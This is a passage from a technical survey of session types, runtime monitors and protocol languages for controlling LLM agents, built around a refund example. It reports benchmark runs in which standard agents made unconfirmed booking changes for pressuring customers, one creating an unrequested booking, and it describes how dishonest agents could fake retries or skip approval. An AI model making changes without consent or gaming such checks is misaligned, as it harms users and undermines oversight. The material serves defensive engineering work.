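A single program can also combine the static check with the monitor. M's team may have typed code for refunds and an old, untyped script for refusals. With gradual session types, the compiler checks the typed code and inserts run-time checks wherever that code passes a channel to the script or takes one back. If a run-time check fails, the system assigns blame by naming the side of the boundary that broke the type.

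*Gradual Session Types* (Igarashi, Thiemann, Vasconcelos and Wadler, 2017) proves type safety, communication safety and blame safety for a language of this kind. Blame safety means that blame never falls on the more precisely typed side. These results do not include deadlock freedom, and the inserted checks could not guarantee it by themselves, because a script that waits forever on the wrong channel may never reach the next check.

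Monitors allow a similar conclusion about blame. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove that if a program passes the type check, its monitor can report only the other side's violations. With several participants, the culprit may be harder to identify. The error signals of van den Heuvel and colleagues identify the participants in a faulty exchange but not which of them caused the fault.

For LLM agents, blame also has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. If a customer persuades M's model to pay before M has asked A, a monitor blames M, because the customer's request was legal and M sent the illegal message.

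### When blocking leaves others waiting

Blocking a message can cause a deadlock. Suppose M's program sends the refund first and then stops, and the monitor drops the refund message. C now waits for a refund and A waits for a question, and M won't send either. The monitor has enforced the rule that M must ask first, which is probably what M's owner wanted, but without the monitor C would have received the refund and only A would be waiting.

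The effect on the others depends on what happens after the violation:

| System | Reaction to a wrong message | Effect on the session |
|---|---|---|
| Bocchi and colleagues | The monitor drops it | The others wait until the sender sends a legal message |
| Bartolo Burlò and colleagues | The monitor halts | Nothing more passes in either direction |
| Van den Heuvel and colleagues | The monitor signals an error | The error spreads to all participants |
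| Sikaroudi | The model receives an error message | The session stays in the same state and the model can try again |

Spreading the error ends the waiting but also ends the session. Returning an error to the sender may let the session recover, but only if the sender can react sensibly. A conventional program that pays first will probably do so again, while a language model that receives the message "ask the approver first" may well comply. None of these reactions itself sends the missing question to A.

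### Withholding tools until they are legal

With Concordat, Sikaroudi's library for LLM agents, the model usually doesn't get the chance to make an illegal call. A programmer writes the agent as a Python class and marks each tool with the state in which it is legal and the state it leads to. From these marks, the library builds a state machine. The refund agent from Sikaroudi's paper looks like this:

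```
start              verify_identity          → verified or denied
verified           propose_refund           → awaiting_approval
awaiting_approval  approve_refund (human)   → refunded or denied
refunded, denied   final
```

If an action can lead to more than one state, something other than the model usually determines which state comes next. For example, the result of `verify_identity` determines whether the customer counts as verified, and a human decides whether the refund goes ahead.

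The library accepts a protocol only if it is well formed, which takes five conditions:

1. There is at least one final state.
2. Final states allow no actions.
3. Every permitted action leads to at least one state.
4. Every state is reachable from the start.
5. Every state can reach a final state.

The fifth condition is the single-agent version of fair termination, since some legal continuation always leads to an end. The model may still not take that continuation. For example, an agent could look up the same booking repeatedly in a state that allows it. Each agent can therefore also have a budget, which in the refund example is 50,000 tokens and ten tool calls. An agent that passes work to another gives it part of its own budget, so no allowance can be used twice. This applies the idea behind linearity to budgets instead of channels.

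Concordat updates the list of tools on every turn and switches off parallel tool calls, because each call may change what is legal next. If a model names a tool that isn't on the list, perhaps because the name appeared in an earlier turn, it gets an error and the tool's code doesn't run. In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer listed. Sikaroudi then explained the changing list in the agent's instructions and made every tool result end with the actions now allowed.

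#### How the inheritance check works

Concordat also rejects an extended agent that bypasses the original agent's protocol, such as FastRefundAgent with its shortcut to "refunded". To find such shortcuts, the library explores every state the extended agent can reach and keeps a set K of the states in which the original agent could be at the same point. The search applies these rules:

- If the extended agent takes one of the original actions, K changes to the states that this action leads to in the original. If there are none, the original did not allow the action here, and the check fails.
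- If the extended agent takes a new action, K stays the same.
- If the extended agent enters a state that also exists in the original, that state must be in K.

FastRefundAgent starts in "start", so K contains only "start". The action `instant_refund` is new, so it does not change K, but it leads to "refunded", which is not in K, so the check fails. An added action that looks up the customer's history and returns to "start" would pass. Both state machines are finite, so the search always ends.

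### Airline customers who refuse to say yes

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The standard agent has this rule in its instructions and can use every tool at any time. The Concordat agent has two states, "chatting" and "confirmed", and can use the tools that change bookings only in "confirmed". A customer message that contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the session to "confirmed", and any other message moves it back to "chatting".

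Neither agent broke the rule with cooperative customers, so Sikaroudi told the customers to be in a hurry and to answer the first request for confirmation with something like "just do it and stop asking". If the agent asked a second time, the customers said yes, so an agent could complete every task without breaking the rule.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
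| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

In one of the gpt-4.1 conversations, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights but refused to confirm. The standard agent created a new booking nobody had asked for. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear "yes", got one, and made the right change.

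The zeros are weak evidence, because the same test for "yes" controls the tools and counts the violations, so the Concordat agent could not make a change that the test would count as unconfirmed. The test is also crude, since "yes, but not that one" would pass. Sikaroudi suggests a confirmation button for real use. How often the standard agent broke the rule is better evidence. Sikaroudi read the customer's last message before 49 of the flagged changes, and the customer had said something close to a yes ("go ahead") in only two cases.

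Neither difference in task success is statistically significant, though 128 runs are too few to rule out a small loss. With Haiku, only the standard agent succeeded in 13 runs. In 11 of these, the Concordat agent handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals, while the standard agent broke the rule by making the change. Part of the standard agent's advantage therefore came from violations that the benchmark rewarded. In the first series of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still got full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

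The handovers show that a model can still respond badly when it cannot act. For the gpt-4.1 test, Sikaroudi added three sentences telling the agent to keep asking and not to transfer a customer just for pushing back. The Concordat agent then transferred 7 customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent. The model had also changed, so the improvement may not be due to the new instructions.

The test covers one domain and two models, one of them from April 2025, and involves only one agent and its customer. Concordat has no global type or projection, which Sikaroudi leaves to future work. Two Concordat agents could therefore each follow a well-formed protocol and still wait for each other, like the buyer and seller who chose different ways to trade.

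### Controlling text, shared results and obligations

Grammar-constrained decoding acts even earlier than Concordat, because the decoder rules out any text that would break a given grammar while the model is writing. It can guarantee, for example, that a refund message consists of one of two labels and a number. Sikaroudi describes withholding tools as a coarser version of the same idea that works with any provider. Grammars and protocols complement each other, because a grammar normally controls a single response while a protocol controls the sequence of turns. A session-type state machine could select a new grammar for each turn, but only if the model's provider allows access to decoding.

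Concordat controls what an agent does, while XFlow (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) controls which of an agent's results others may use. An author writes a protocol in readable text with formal blocks, and a compiler turns it into a program. The agents share information through "symbols", which are typed storage cells. A value that an agent writes starts as "proposed". It becomes "validated" after the system has checked its format and the rules for the cell, and "committed" when it meets the author's policy for that cell, which may require a human. If a value changes later, the system can invalidate or recompute everything that depends on it.

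Each symbol can also restrict who may propose a value. In a refund workflow, only the approver could write to the symbol "approved". If another agent reported "Approved and filed", as one did in the contract negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, the claim would be treated as ordinary text and would not allow the payment. Li, Peng and colleagues report better reliability on customer service, long documents and software tasks. But a committed value can be wrong even if it has the right format and comes from the right agent.

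#### Temporal contracts

A session type lists everything a participant may do. This is inconvenient for an agent with hundreds of tools when only a few combinations are dangerous. Temporal contracts instead state individual rules about the order of actions and leave everything else open. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write such rules in a temporal logic for finite sequences and compile each one into a state machine that checks the agent's tool calls. For the merchant, two contracts might be:

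```
no send_refund before an approval
every request is eventually followed by a refund or a refusal
```

The first rule works like a monitor. If the model calls `send_refund` too early, no later action can repair the violation, so the system blocks the call. Under the second rule, a refund or a refusal may still come as long as the session continues, so the contract stays "active" and the system blocks nothing. The contract fails only when the session ends without an answer, which is too late to help the customer. The logic can express the requirement that M eventually answer, but the checker can only record a violation after the session ends.

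Xiao and colleagues divide each contract into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. An assumption might be that the policy service supplies valid authorisation data. If it doesn't, the failure is attributed to the environment rather than the agent, which is another form of blame assignment. On four benchmarks, the method was competitive with language models used as judges and with other safeguards, and it took far less time per call. Because the check doesn't use a language model, the same sequence of actions always gets the same verdict.

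### Decisions based on what has arrived

When several agents work at once, even a check made honestly can rely on outdated information. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends ZipperGen with conditions that account for this. An agent that owns a branch or loop can base its decision on other agents' past states, but only on those that have causally reached it, meaning that a message or chain of messages sent after the state occurred has arrived at the agent.

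Bollig's example is a code review. A test runner and a security agent examine a proposed change to a program, and a committer decides whether to merge it. The committer's condition is roughly this:

```
the latest visible test result concerns this version
and the tests have passed, with no failure or restart since
and the latest visible security result concerns this version
and the scan has cleared it, with no critical issue or restart since
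```

Comparing the versions prevents the common mistake of accepting an old test result after the code has changed. But suppose the committer receives a passing result and a further test then fails. The committer decides before the failure message arrives. It has a valid pass, so its condition is true and it merges the change.

A central monitor that logged all messages in the order they were sent would have blocked the merge. The committer has no such log, and waiting for one could take as long as the slowest message. Causal Past Logic makes the decision correct given the available information, but the decision can still be wrong. If a late failure is unacceptable, the designer has to change the protocol so that the test runner first confirms that all tests have finished. The committer then has to wait for this confirmation, and will wait forever if the test runner never sends it.

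To evaluate a condition, each agent counts the events it can see from every other agent and stores the latest values that the conditions need. It attaches both to every message. The receiver compares the counts and keeps the newer information, so a late message can't overwrite a newer result. Bollig proved, and checked in Lean, that the value an agent computes this way always matches the condition's formal meaning.

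The overhead is small. In the code review, it was less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and 1.2 kilobytes per message. But the added data grows with the number of agents. In another benchmark, it rose from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes as the number of agents increased from 2 to 32.

Language models can write such conditions too. Bollig gave a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra two small tasks, three times each, and all six final workflows were correct. In one run, an earlier version of the workflow evaluated the condition on the wrong agent's history. ZipperGen's validator accepted that version, but the coding agent's own tests revealed the mistake.

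The same technique could help the customer, C, in the refund protocol. M's refund message would carry M's latest information about A, and C could accept the refund only if that information included an approval. This works in ZipperGen because the ZipperGen runtime attaches the information. If M's owner runs a different program, M can attach an approval that A never gave.

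## Timeouts, crash handling and cryptographic checks

Even with monitors, a participant may stop answering, and M may forge A's approval. Extensions of session types deal with the first problem by specifying what each program does when another participant fails. Cryptography deals with much of the second by giving each program evidence of what the others did.

### Leaving a session early

Linearity forbids a program from stopping partway through its local type. Affine session types let a program carry out each step at most once and drop the rest. A program that stops early must cancel the session, so that a partner waiting for a message gets an exception instead of waiting forever.

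Barwell, Scalas and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Multiparty Session Types with Crash-Stop Failures*, credit the idea to Mostrous and Vasconcelos. In 2019 Fowler, Lindley, Morris and Decova combined it with exception handling in a typed functional language. When a piece of code fails there, the failure spreads to the sessions it was using. Suppose M's call to a language model returns an error in the middle of a refund. M's program raises an exception, and C's program then runs whatever its programmers wrote for this case, such as a message asking the customer to try again later. (The 2019 language has only two-party sessions, but later work extended affine types to any number of participants.)

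This removes a deadlock without changing the protocol, but the type doesn't specify what happens next. C and M may both stop cleanly and still disagree about whether the refund is pending. The method also handles only failures that a program notices itself, so a machine that loses power doesn't cancel anything.

### A branch for "M has crashed"

Barwell and colleagues make failure part of the type by reserving a label, `crash`, that no program can send. A program waiting for a message takes the `crash` branch if the sender has stopped permanently. The designer also lists the roles assumed never to crash, which can range from none of the roles to all of them.

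The 2022 paper works with local types and a model checker. Barwell, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Crash-Stop Failures in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types*, start from a global type instead, and projection fails unless every message from an unreliable role has a crash branch. If C and A are reliable and M is not, the refund protocol becomes:

```
C → M : request .
M → A : { ask   . A → M : { approve . M → C : { refund  . end, crash . end },
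                            deny    . M → C : { refusal . end, crash . end } },
          crash . M → C : { refusal . end, crash . end } }
```

The last line looks odd, because a crashed merchant can't send a refusal. It is there for C's sake. C doesn't know whether M ever asked A, so its part in this branch must merge with its parts in the others, and the notation doesn't allow `crash` as the only label. M's local type stays as it was. The other two become:

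```
C :  M ⊕ request . M & { refund . end, refusal . end, crash . end }

A :  M & { ask . M ⊕ { approve . end, deny . end }, crash . end }
```

In the original protocol, if M lost power just after the request, C and A waited forever. Now both detect the crash and finish. If M crashes just after sending the refund, C still gets it, because a program reads the messages in its queue before it takes a crash branch. But a customer program that ends in the crash branch can't tell whether A had approved. The designer could let C ask A, but A would then have to stay in the session until it knew that C had an answer.

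A crash branch can also redirect the work to a backup. In the 2022 paper's example, a client asks a server for an internet address and, if that server crashes, asks a backup server instead. The backup starts only once it has also detected the crash.

#### How the protocol grows

The refund protocol had two possible endings and now has five, because M may crash before asking, after an approval, or after a denial. If A may crash too, M needs a branch in which it tells C about the crash. M may itself crash before telling C, so the total rises to seven.

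When roles can crash, the number of states grows much faster in larger protocols. The address lookup has 10 reachable states without crashes, and 101 with an unreliable server and its backup. Barwell and colleagues also rewrote a standard example, in which two buyers split the price of a book, so that no role is reliable. This version has 1,409 states and 10,248 transitions. They warn that a designer can easily overlook a case. Their model checker verified all the properties of this protocol within 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a load-time check.

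Crash branches also expose a weakness in the earlier negotiation protocol, in which C and A agree to a proposal and then wait for M to send "start". Suppose M sends "start" to C and crashes before sending it to A. C begins the new protocol, but A detects only that M has crashed. In a global type, the designer has to write a continuation for this case, and C's part in that continuation must merge with C's part in the normal one. A can't leave the session if C's next message is for A. The same problem occurs in database transactions, which the 2023 paper uses as its main case study.

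#### What the crash theorems assume

Both papers prove that well-typed programs remain safe and conform to their types even when unreliable roles crash. The results also cover deadlock freedom and liveness, which the 2023 paper gets from projection and the 2022 paper checks on the local types. As before, the deadlock results apply within a single session.

They also require an environment in which a crashed role never comes back, a message is lost only if its receiver has crashed, and a receiver never mistakes a slow sender for a crashed one. The last condition is hard to meet when programs run on different machines, because M can observe only that A's answer hasn't arrived.

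### Timeouts when nobody can detect a crash

*MAGπ* (Le Brun and Dardha, 2023) does not use crash detection. Instead, a receive may have a timeout branch, which handles an assumed failure rather than a confirmed one. The timeout has no fixed length and may fire at any moment, even when the message has already arrived, so the proofs hold for whatever waiting time a programmer chooses. The theory covers lost, delayed and reordered messages, crashes, broken links and network partitions.

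Reliability here depends on who is asking, because each role has its own list of roles it can count on. Suppose C and M have a reliable connection to each other, but the one between M and A may fail. *MAGπ* has no global types, so the designer writes the local types directly:

```
C :  M ⊕ request . M & { refund . end, refusal . end }

M :  C & request . A ⊕ ask .
     A & { approve . C ⊕ refund  . end,
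           deny    . C ⊕ refusal . end,
           timeout . C ⊕ refusal . end }

A :  M & { ask     . M ⊕ { approve . end, deny . end },
           timeout . end }
```

If A never answers, M times out and C gets a refusal, so A's silence no longer causes a deadlock. A also needs a timeout, because M's question may get lost. C isn't allowed one. The type system requires a timeout wherever a message may fail to arrive and forbids one where every possible sender is reliable.

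C's guarantee therefore still depends on M. If M may crash, C needs a timeout too, and C may then stop waiting for a merchant that was about to pay.

Le Brun and Dardha prove that programs inherit deadlock freedom, termination and liveness from their local types when each program plays one role in a single session. A checker can always decide these properties if the number of messages in transit is bounded.

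#### Late answers

Suppose M gives up after ten minutes and A approves after an hour. M has already finished, so it never reads the approval. The theory has to permit this, because leftover messages can't be ruled out on a network with delays. But A's records now show an approved refund while C has a refusal, even though all three followed their types. M could send A a final "closed" message, but that may also get lost, and A would need another timeout to wait for it.

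Retries can do more damage. Le Brun and Dardha's running example is the ping utility, which tests whether a machine is reachable. Their version sends a "ping" up to three times and reports failure after the third timeout. It may take a late reply to the first ping for a reply to the second, but this is harmless because every reply means the same thing. But if M asks A about a refund of $50, times out, and asks again about $80 because the first amount was wrong, M cannot tell a late approval of $50 from an approval of $80.

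Using a separate label for each attempt, such as "approve1" and "approve2", prevents M from mistaking an old approval for the answer to its second question. While M waits for that answer, it leaves an old "approve1" unread.

In the later paper *MAGπ!*, Le Brun and Dardha (2024) say that requiring a timeout for every possible loss is unnecessarily strict. They add replicated servers, which are always available. An approver modelled as such a server can answer any number of questions from anyone, so it needs no timeout while waiting for one from M.

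#### Deadlines in the type

Hou and Lagaillardie (2024), in *Fearless Asynchronous Communications with Timed Multiparty Session Protocols*, add times to the types. Each message has a time window for the sender and another for the receiver, and each role measures its window on its own clock. In their example, a satellite must forward sensor data to a server between 6 and 7 time units after the last reset. If the satellite sends at 6.5 and the server listens only from 6 to 6.3, both follow their types, but the server misses the message. An earlier theory excluded such protocols by requiring that a receiver never have to wait for a sender that is on time. Hou and Lagaillardie consider this requirement impractical and allow the protocols it excluded.

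In exchange, any timeout ends the whole session. Every participant is notified and runs its own exception code, and the system discards the messages still in the queues. A late approval therefore can't affect anything inside the session. But M also can't treat A's silence as a refusal, so C learns only that the session has failed. If M has already told its bank to pay, ending the session doesn't reverse the payment.

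Hou and Lagaillardie prove deadlock freedom for this system. They also built a Rust toolchain, which ran only slightly slower than an untimed version. Their model assumes that notices are never lost, but a broken link between M and C could stop C from receiving the notice that the session is over.

| Approach | Who may fail | What has to hold | What the others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine sessions | A program that can still cancel | The cancellation reaches its partners | Run their exception code |
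| Crash-stop types | Any role not declared reliable | Crashes are permanent and detection is accurate | Take the crash branch |
| *MAGπ* | Any role or link not declared reliable | Timeouts cover every unreliable sender | Take the timeout branch |
| Timed types | Any role that misses a deadline | The timeout notice reaches everyone | End the session |

In all four, every program must have passed its check. A merchant that pays after a denial falls outside every row.

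### Participants who break the rules on purpose

Programs that cannot trust their partners have to check on them. Bhargavan, Corin, Deniélou and colleagues (2007) built a compiler that generates these checks from the session description. On their project page, *Secure Sessions*, they point out that programmers who write the checks by hand lose most of the benefit of session types.

For programmers, the main result of *A Secure Compiler for Session Abstractions*, by Corin, Deniélou and colleagues, is that anyone who writes a program on top of the generated code may reason as if all the other participants complied with their roles, without trusting the software those participants run. A second compiler, described by Bhargavan, Corin and colleagues in *Cryptographic Protocol Synthesis and Verification for Multiparty Sessions* (2009), also covers data that participants share. According to Leifer,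 in *Secure protocol synthesis for multi-party sessions*, this compiler's adversary may control the network and any coalition of participants, and the team verified the generated code with a type system for cryptography.

The refund protocol could use digital signatures for such checks. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can verify.

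1. The participants agree on a fresh session number, which every signature covers.
2. C signs its request.
3. M passes the signed request on to A with its question, so M can't invent a customer.
4. A signs its answer.
5. M attaches A's signed answer to its message to C. C accepts a refund only with a signed "approve", and a refusal only with a signed "deny".

C can now detect when the merchant M pays without asking or after a denial. It can also detect an old approval reused from another session, because the approval has the wrong number. If A signs the amount as well, C can detect when M changes $80 to $50. These checks require C to have A's public key, whereas in the original protocol C could ignore A.

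These checks protect only what honest participants accept. If C and M are both dishonest, M can pay C without involving A, since neither will look for a signature. The merchant's owner, who loses the money, would do better to add the bank to the protocol as a role that pays only on a signed approval.

#### Refusing to continue

Signatures cannot force M to send a message. M may receive a denial and never pass it on, and an adversary that controls the network can block every message. The cryptographic result therefore rules out false runs but not endless waiting, so C still needs a timeout.

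Timeouts are hard to combine with signatures because a participant that doesn't answer signs nothing. If A doesn't answer, the timeout branch has M send a refusal without a signed answer from A. C must therefore accept some refusals without evidence, which lets a dishonest merchant turn down any request by claiming that A was silent. This is bad for C but doesn't harm M's owner. Some companies might prefer to treat an approver's silence as consent, but M could then pay anyone it liked and claim that A hadn't answered. A timeout branch should lead only to outcomes that the waiting participant could be trusted to choose alone.

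### Slow, repeated and contradictory answers

LLM agents do crash, and their owners may be dishonest, but many of the agents' faults are of other kinds, such as taking much longer than usual, repeating an action, or answering the same question differently the second time.

Crash branches rely on the assumption, required by the crash-stop theorems, that a crashed role sends no more messages. A slow model can break this assumption, because A may still answer after M's time limit expires and M declares it dead. The code around A's model can restore the assumption by ending the model call when the limit expires, discarding any later output and leaving the session for good. For the other roles, this is a clean crash, even though the model might have answered a minute later. M can't impose this on an approver that another company runs, so M has to use a timeout and tolerate late answers.

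Repeated requests often come from attempts to recover from a failure. An agent calls send_refund, gets no confirmation and calls it again, although the first payment went through. Le Brun and Dardha mention duplicated messages as a fault of real networks, but *MAGπ* has no rule for copying a message. The usual defence is to number each request so that the payment service can ignore one it has already handled.

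Contradictory answers are harder to classify. Distributed-systems researchers call a fault Byzantine if a participant may behave in any way, including telling different partners different things, and Le Brun and Dardha leave such faults to future work. But an approver that denies a refund and then approves it when M asks again hasn't broken its type, which allows either answer each time, and both of its signatures are genuine.

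If a protocol allows retries, M can pretend that its first approval request timed out and keep resending it until A's model returns a yes. Each request looks like a genuine retry, and a limit of three attempts still gives M three chances. A's program can prevent this by storing its first answer to each request and returning that answer to every retry instead of calling the model again.

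## What message order leaves out: content, meaning and incentives

Suppose C asks M for a refund of $50. M asks A to approve $80, A approves, and M sends C $50. Every message has a permitted label, comes in the permitted order and contains a number where the type requires one. The run satisfies all three local types, yet M has misled A, and $30 of the approved money is unaccounted for.

### Conditions on values

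A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached. For example, `x : int{x ≥ 0}` is the type of integers that are not negative. Zhou, Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Statically Verified Refinements for Multiparty Protocols*, add such conditions to global types, where the condition on one message may mention values from earlier messages. The refund protocol could then look like this:

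```
C → M : request(claim : int{claim > 0}) .
M → A : ask(amount : int{amount = claim}) .
A → M : { approve(limit : int{0 < limit ≤ amount}) .
             M → C : refund(paid : int{0 < paid ≤ limit}) . end,
          deny . M → C : refusal . end }
```

M's program now fails its check if it could ask about $80 after a claim of $50. A program that always pays the full claim also fails, because A may have approved less. F\*, a programming language for verified software, runs the check by sending each condition to an automatic solver. The program passes only if the solver can prove that each condition holds for every possible value.

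Ordinary projection drops messages between other roles, but a condition may depend on what those messages contained. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep such values in the local type as "erased" variables, which the checker can use in proofs but the program cannot read. In their example, a player guesses a secret number from 0 to 99. If the answer to a guess x is "higher", the player's program guesses x + 1 next, and the checker must prove that this is still below 100. It can do so because the secret is at most 99 and greater than x, which means x is at most 98 and x + 1 is at most 99.

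The guarantee depends on the sender having passed its check, because the receiving code doesn't test whether the value meets its condition. A's program would therefore accept $80 from an unchecked M. A never sees C's claim, so it couldn't test the amount anyway. A monitor at M's boundary could compare the two amounts, since both pass through it, and so could A if M had to forward C's signed request.

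Conditions can also leave a participant with nothing legal to send. Suppose A may approve only amounts below $100 and deny only amounts above $100. At exactly $100, it can do neither. Zhou and colleagues give a similar example. Their progress theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem is about types and counts a message as a possible step even if no value meets its condition. F\* would accept an approver that raises an exception or loops forever at $100, and M would then wait for an answer. The theorem also assumes synchronous communication and plain merging, so it doesn't cover the refund protocol, although the toolchain uses a more permissive merge.

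Generating and checking the code took two to six seconds for each of nine examples from the literature. A protocol with 25 exchanges per round took about three and a half minutes, which is long for a load-time check. The finished programs ran as fast as untyped ones.

No condition on messages can establish that a message is true. C may claim $50 for a lamp that arrived intact. The designer could add a field called "damaged" and require it to be true, but a dishonest customer would fill in "true". Adding an inspector, as in the piano refund, only changes whose word the protocol relies on. Even when nobody lies, a condition can fail to capture what a message means. Concordat's consent test, for example, would accept "yes, but not that one".

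### Why an agent would follow the protocol

An agent that works for the merchant may have a reason to inflate the amount, and a session type does not represent that reason. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection against choreographies, which are global programs that a compiler projects to each participant, much as ZipperGen projects its workflows. Choreographies rely on participants cooperating but include no explanation of why a self-interested agent would.

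Their standard example is a bookseller. The buyer sends a title, the seller looks up the price, and the buyer accepts if the price is within budget. Pact, their language, replaces the fixed rules with open decisions. In simplified notation:

```
quality = world.choose            chance
buyer.values(quality)             what the buyer cares about
buyer → seller : title
price = seller.choose             the seller's decision
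seller → buyer : price
if buyer.choose                   the buyer's decision
   exchange book for price
```

The seller may now set any price, perhaps a higher one for a buyer who seems keen. The `values` line lists something the buyer cares about but not how much, since no sensible agent would reveal that honestly. The language assumes that everyone values money. Agents start negotiating from these declarations, and a buyer that declares no interest in the book invites offers in which it pays and gets nothing. The book's quality is a chance variable, and each agent supplies its own beliefs about it.

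With these additions, every protocol corresponds to a game-theoretic game, and a solver can compute how the participants should play it. In Gopinathan and colleagues' solver, the buyer imagines a seller who knows a book's quality and picks a price, then uses the actual price to estimate the quality. The seller imagines such a buyer, and so on down to a fixed depth. At the shallowest level, the buyer takes a high price as a sign of a good book, so a seller who anticipates this charges a high price for any book. As the depth increases, the buyer trusts the price less, and the chance of acceptance varies less with the price.

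This resembles the "market for lemons" that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay full price for a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling. The solver reproduces the buyers' distrust, but Gopinathan and colleagues do not report that good sellers leave.

The same analysis could help with the refund protocol. If the designer marked the amount in M's question as M's own choice, a solver could show that M gains by inflating it. The designer might then have C send its claim directly to A.

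However, the game contains only the decisions the designer has marked. In the ordinary bookseller choreography, the seller's program sends the book and then waits for the money. A selfish buyer would keep both the book and the money, but `exchange` is not a choice in Pact's version, so the solver's analysis leaves out that possibility. The designer would have to add the decision to pay, or use a device that enforces the exchange.

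Pact is currently a Python library, with the solver as its first analysis. Gopinathan and colleagues have yet to define Pact's semantics formally and prove that the projection to games is correct. They are also working on checks of incentive compatibility, which would test whether following the protocol honestly is in each participant's interest.

### Protocols that state information instead of order

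Munindar Singh, Amit Chopra and colleagues, who study multi-agent systems, make a more basic objection. They argue that a protocol should specify what information each message needs and what it creates, and that messages should follow an order only where one needs information from another. Singh's language BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, dates from 2011. In it, the refund protocol might look like this:

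```
C → M : request [out ID key, out claim]
M → A : ask     [in ID key, in claim, out asked]
A → M : approve [in ID key, in claim, out decision, out limit]
A → M : deny    [in ID key, in claim, out decision, out denied]
M → C : refund  [in ID key, in limit, out outcome]
M → C : refusal [in ID key, in denied, out outcome]
```

The order of the lines does not matter. A sender must already know every value marked `in` and must not yet know any value marked `out`, which it creates by sending the message. A value marked `nil` is one that the sender must not know and does not create. The `key` identifies one run of the protocol, and once a sender creates a value, that value cannot change within the run.

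M can't pay before A approves, because "refund" needs a limit and only "approve" creates one. A can't both approve and deny, because each message creates the decision, which can be created only once. If the claim is for $50 and M asks A about $80, M breaks the protocol without any added condition, because the claim has only one value per run. But the rules contain no arithmetic, so M's own code has to keep the payment within the limit. If nothing checks M's messages, M can still lie to A, which never sees the original claim.

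#### Agents that choose among enabled messages

*Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) presents a way to program agents for such protocols. An adapter around each agent records every message the agent sends or receives, and works out which messages the agent has the information to send. It passes these to the programmer's decision code as forms, with the known values filled in and the others blank. The decision code, which could call a language model, fills in the ones to send. If it fills in both "buy" and "reject" for the same quote, the adapter sends neither.

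Christie and colleagues prove that agents built this way stay within the protocol. They also prove that every run the protocol allows could be produced by some decision code, provided all messages arrive. An agent can take part in several protocols at once, and as in Maty, it never blocks while waiting for one particular message.

The protocols don't enforce dependencies that exist only in the decision code. In one example, a buyer uses a separate protocol to ask a colleague to approve each purchase. Buying doesn't need any value that the approval creates, so only the buyer's own code can make the purchase wait for approval.

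The adapter accepts messages in any order. Christie and colleagues' implementation uses UDP, an internet transport that may lose or reorder messages. An agent can safely resend a message because a duplicate has no effect. If a seller sends a quote and then withdraws it, and the withdrawal arrives first, the adapter records the withdrawal and never offers the form for buying at that price. But if the buyer has already sent "buy" when the withdrawal arrives, the two agents have made conflicting decisions, and the protocol has to specify which one counts.

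#### Checking for conflicts before a run

*Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2026) presents a language that makes such conflicts explicit. A designer lists each role's actions and adds three kinds of rules. A `sayso` rule specifies which roles may set a value and which has priority if several try. A `nono` rule makes two actions mutually exclusive, and a `nogo` rule blocks one action once another has happened.

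A Langshaw protocol is safe if different roles can never perform two mutually exclusive actions in the same run. In one version of a purchase protocol, the designer makes "reject" and "deliver" mutually exclusive but forgets to do the same for "accept" and "reject". The buyer accepts, and the seller instructs the shipper. The buyer then changes its mind and rejects just as the shipper delivers. Both acted legally given what they knew, but their actions are mutually exclusive, so the protocol is unsafe. Making "accept" and "reject" mutually exclusive removes the fault, because both are the buyer's own actions and the buyer knows which it has taken.

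The checker finds such faults by building a tree of the states the agents can reach, leaving out branches that differ from others only in harmless ways. To test safety, it looks for a branch that contains both forbidden actions. To test liveness, it looks for a branch that ends before the protocol is complete, which for this purchase means before a rejection or delivery. The liveness test took about half a second for the purchase protocol and a tenth of a second for a refund protocol, so it could run at load time.

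"Liveness" has a weaker meaning here than in the rest of this discussion, closer to deadlock freedom. A branch ends only when no agent has a possible action left, so an agent that could act but never does is not violating it.

A compiler then translates the protocol into BSPL and adds back some of the message order that the designer left out. For example, if the buyer and the seller may both name the item but the buyer has priority, the seller has to wait until the buyer sends a message passing on the right to name it.

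#### A test on a commerce standard

*Strabo* applies Langshaw to the checkout part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a Google-led standard for shopping by AI agents. UCP consists of data formats, prose and examples. It works only if the customer's agent waits for a reply to each request before sending the next, but it never makes this requirement explicit. Suppose the agent changes an order and immediately tells the merchant to complete it. If the change arrives after the request to complete, the merchant may complete the old order.

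In the Langshaw version, nobody can change a checkout, so the customer's agent has to cancel it and create a new one. The merchant always knows which order it is completing, but can't tell a revised order from an abandoned one.

Agents built this way completed checkouts with Google's sample merchant server. The customer's agent took 97 lines of code, compared with 915 for Google's sample client, although Strabo also needed 163 lines to translate between the two systems. The test covered only checkout and did not check conformance exhaustively. The agents also shared a central server that settled simultaneous actions, so the test doesn't show how well the method works without one.

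### Payment and delivery in either order

In *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, Chopra, Christie and Singh compare the two approaches on a purchase in which the order of two messages doesn't matter. A buyer B requests an item from a seller S. B may then pay and S may ship, in either order or at the same time. In BSPL this is easy to write:

```
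B → S : request [out ID key, out item]
B → S : payment [in ID key, in item, out paid]
S → B : goods   [in ID key, in item, out shipped]
```

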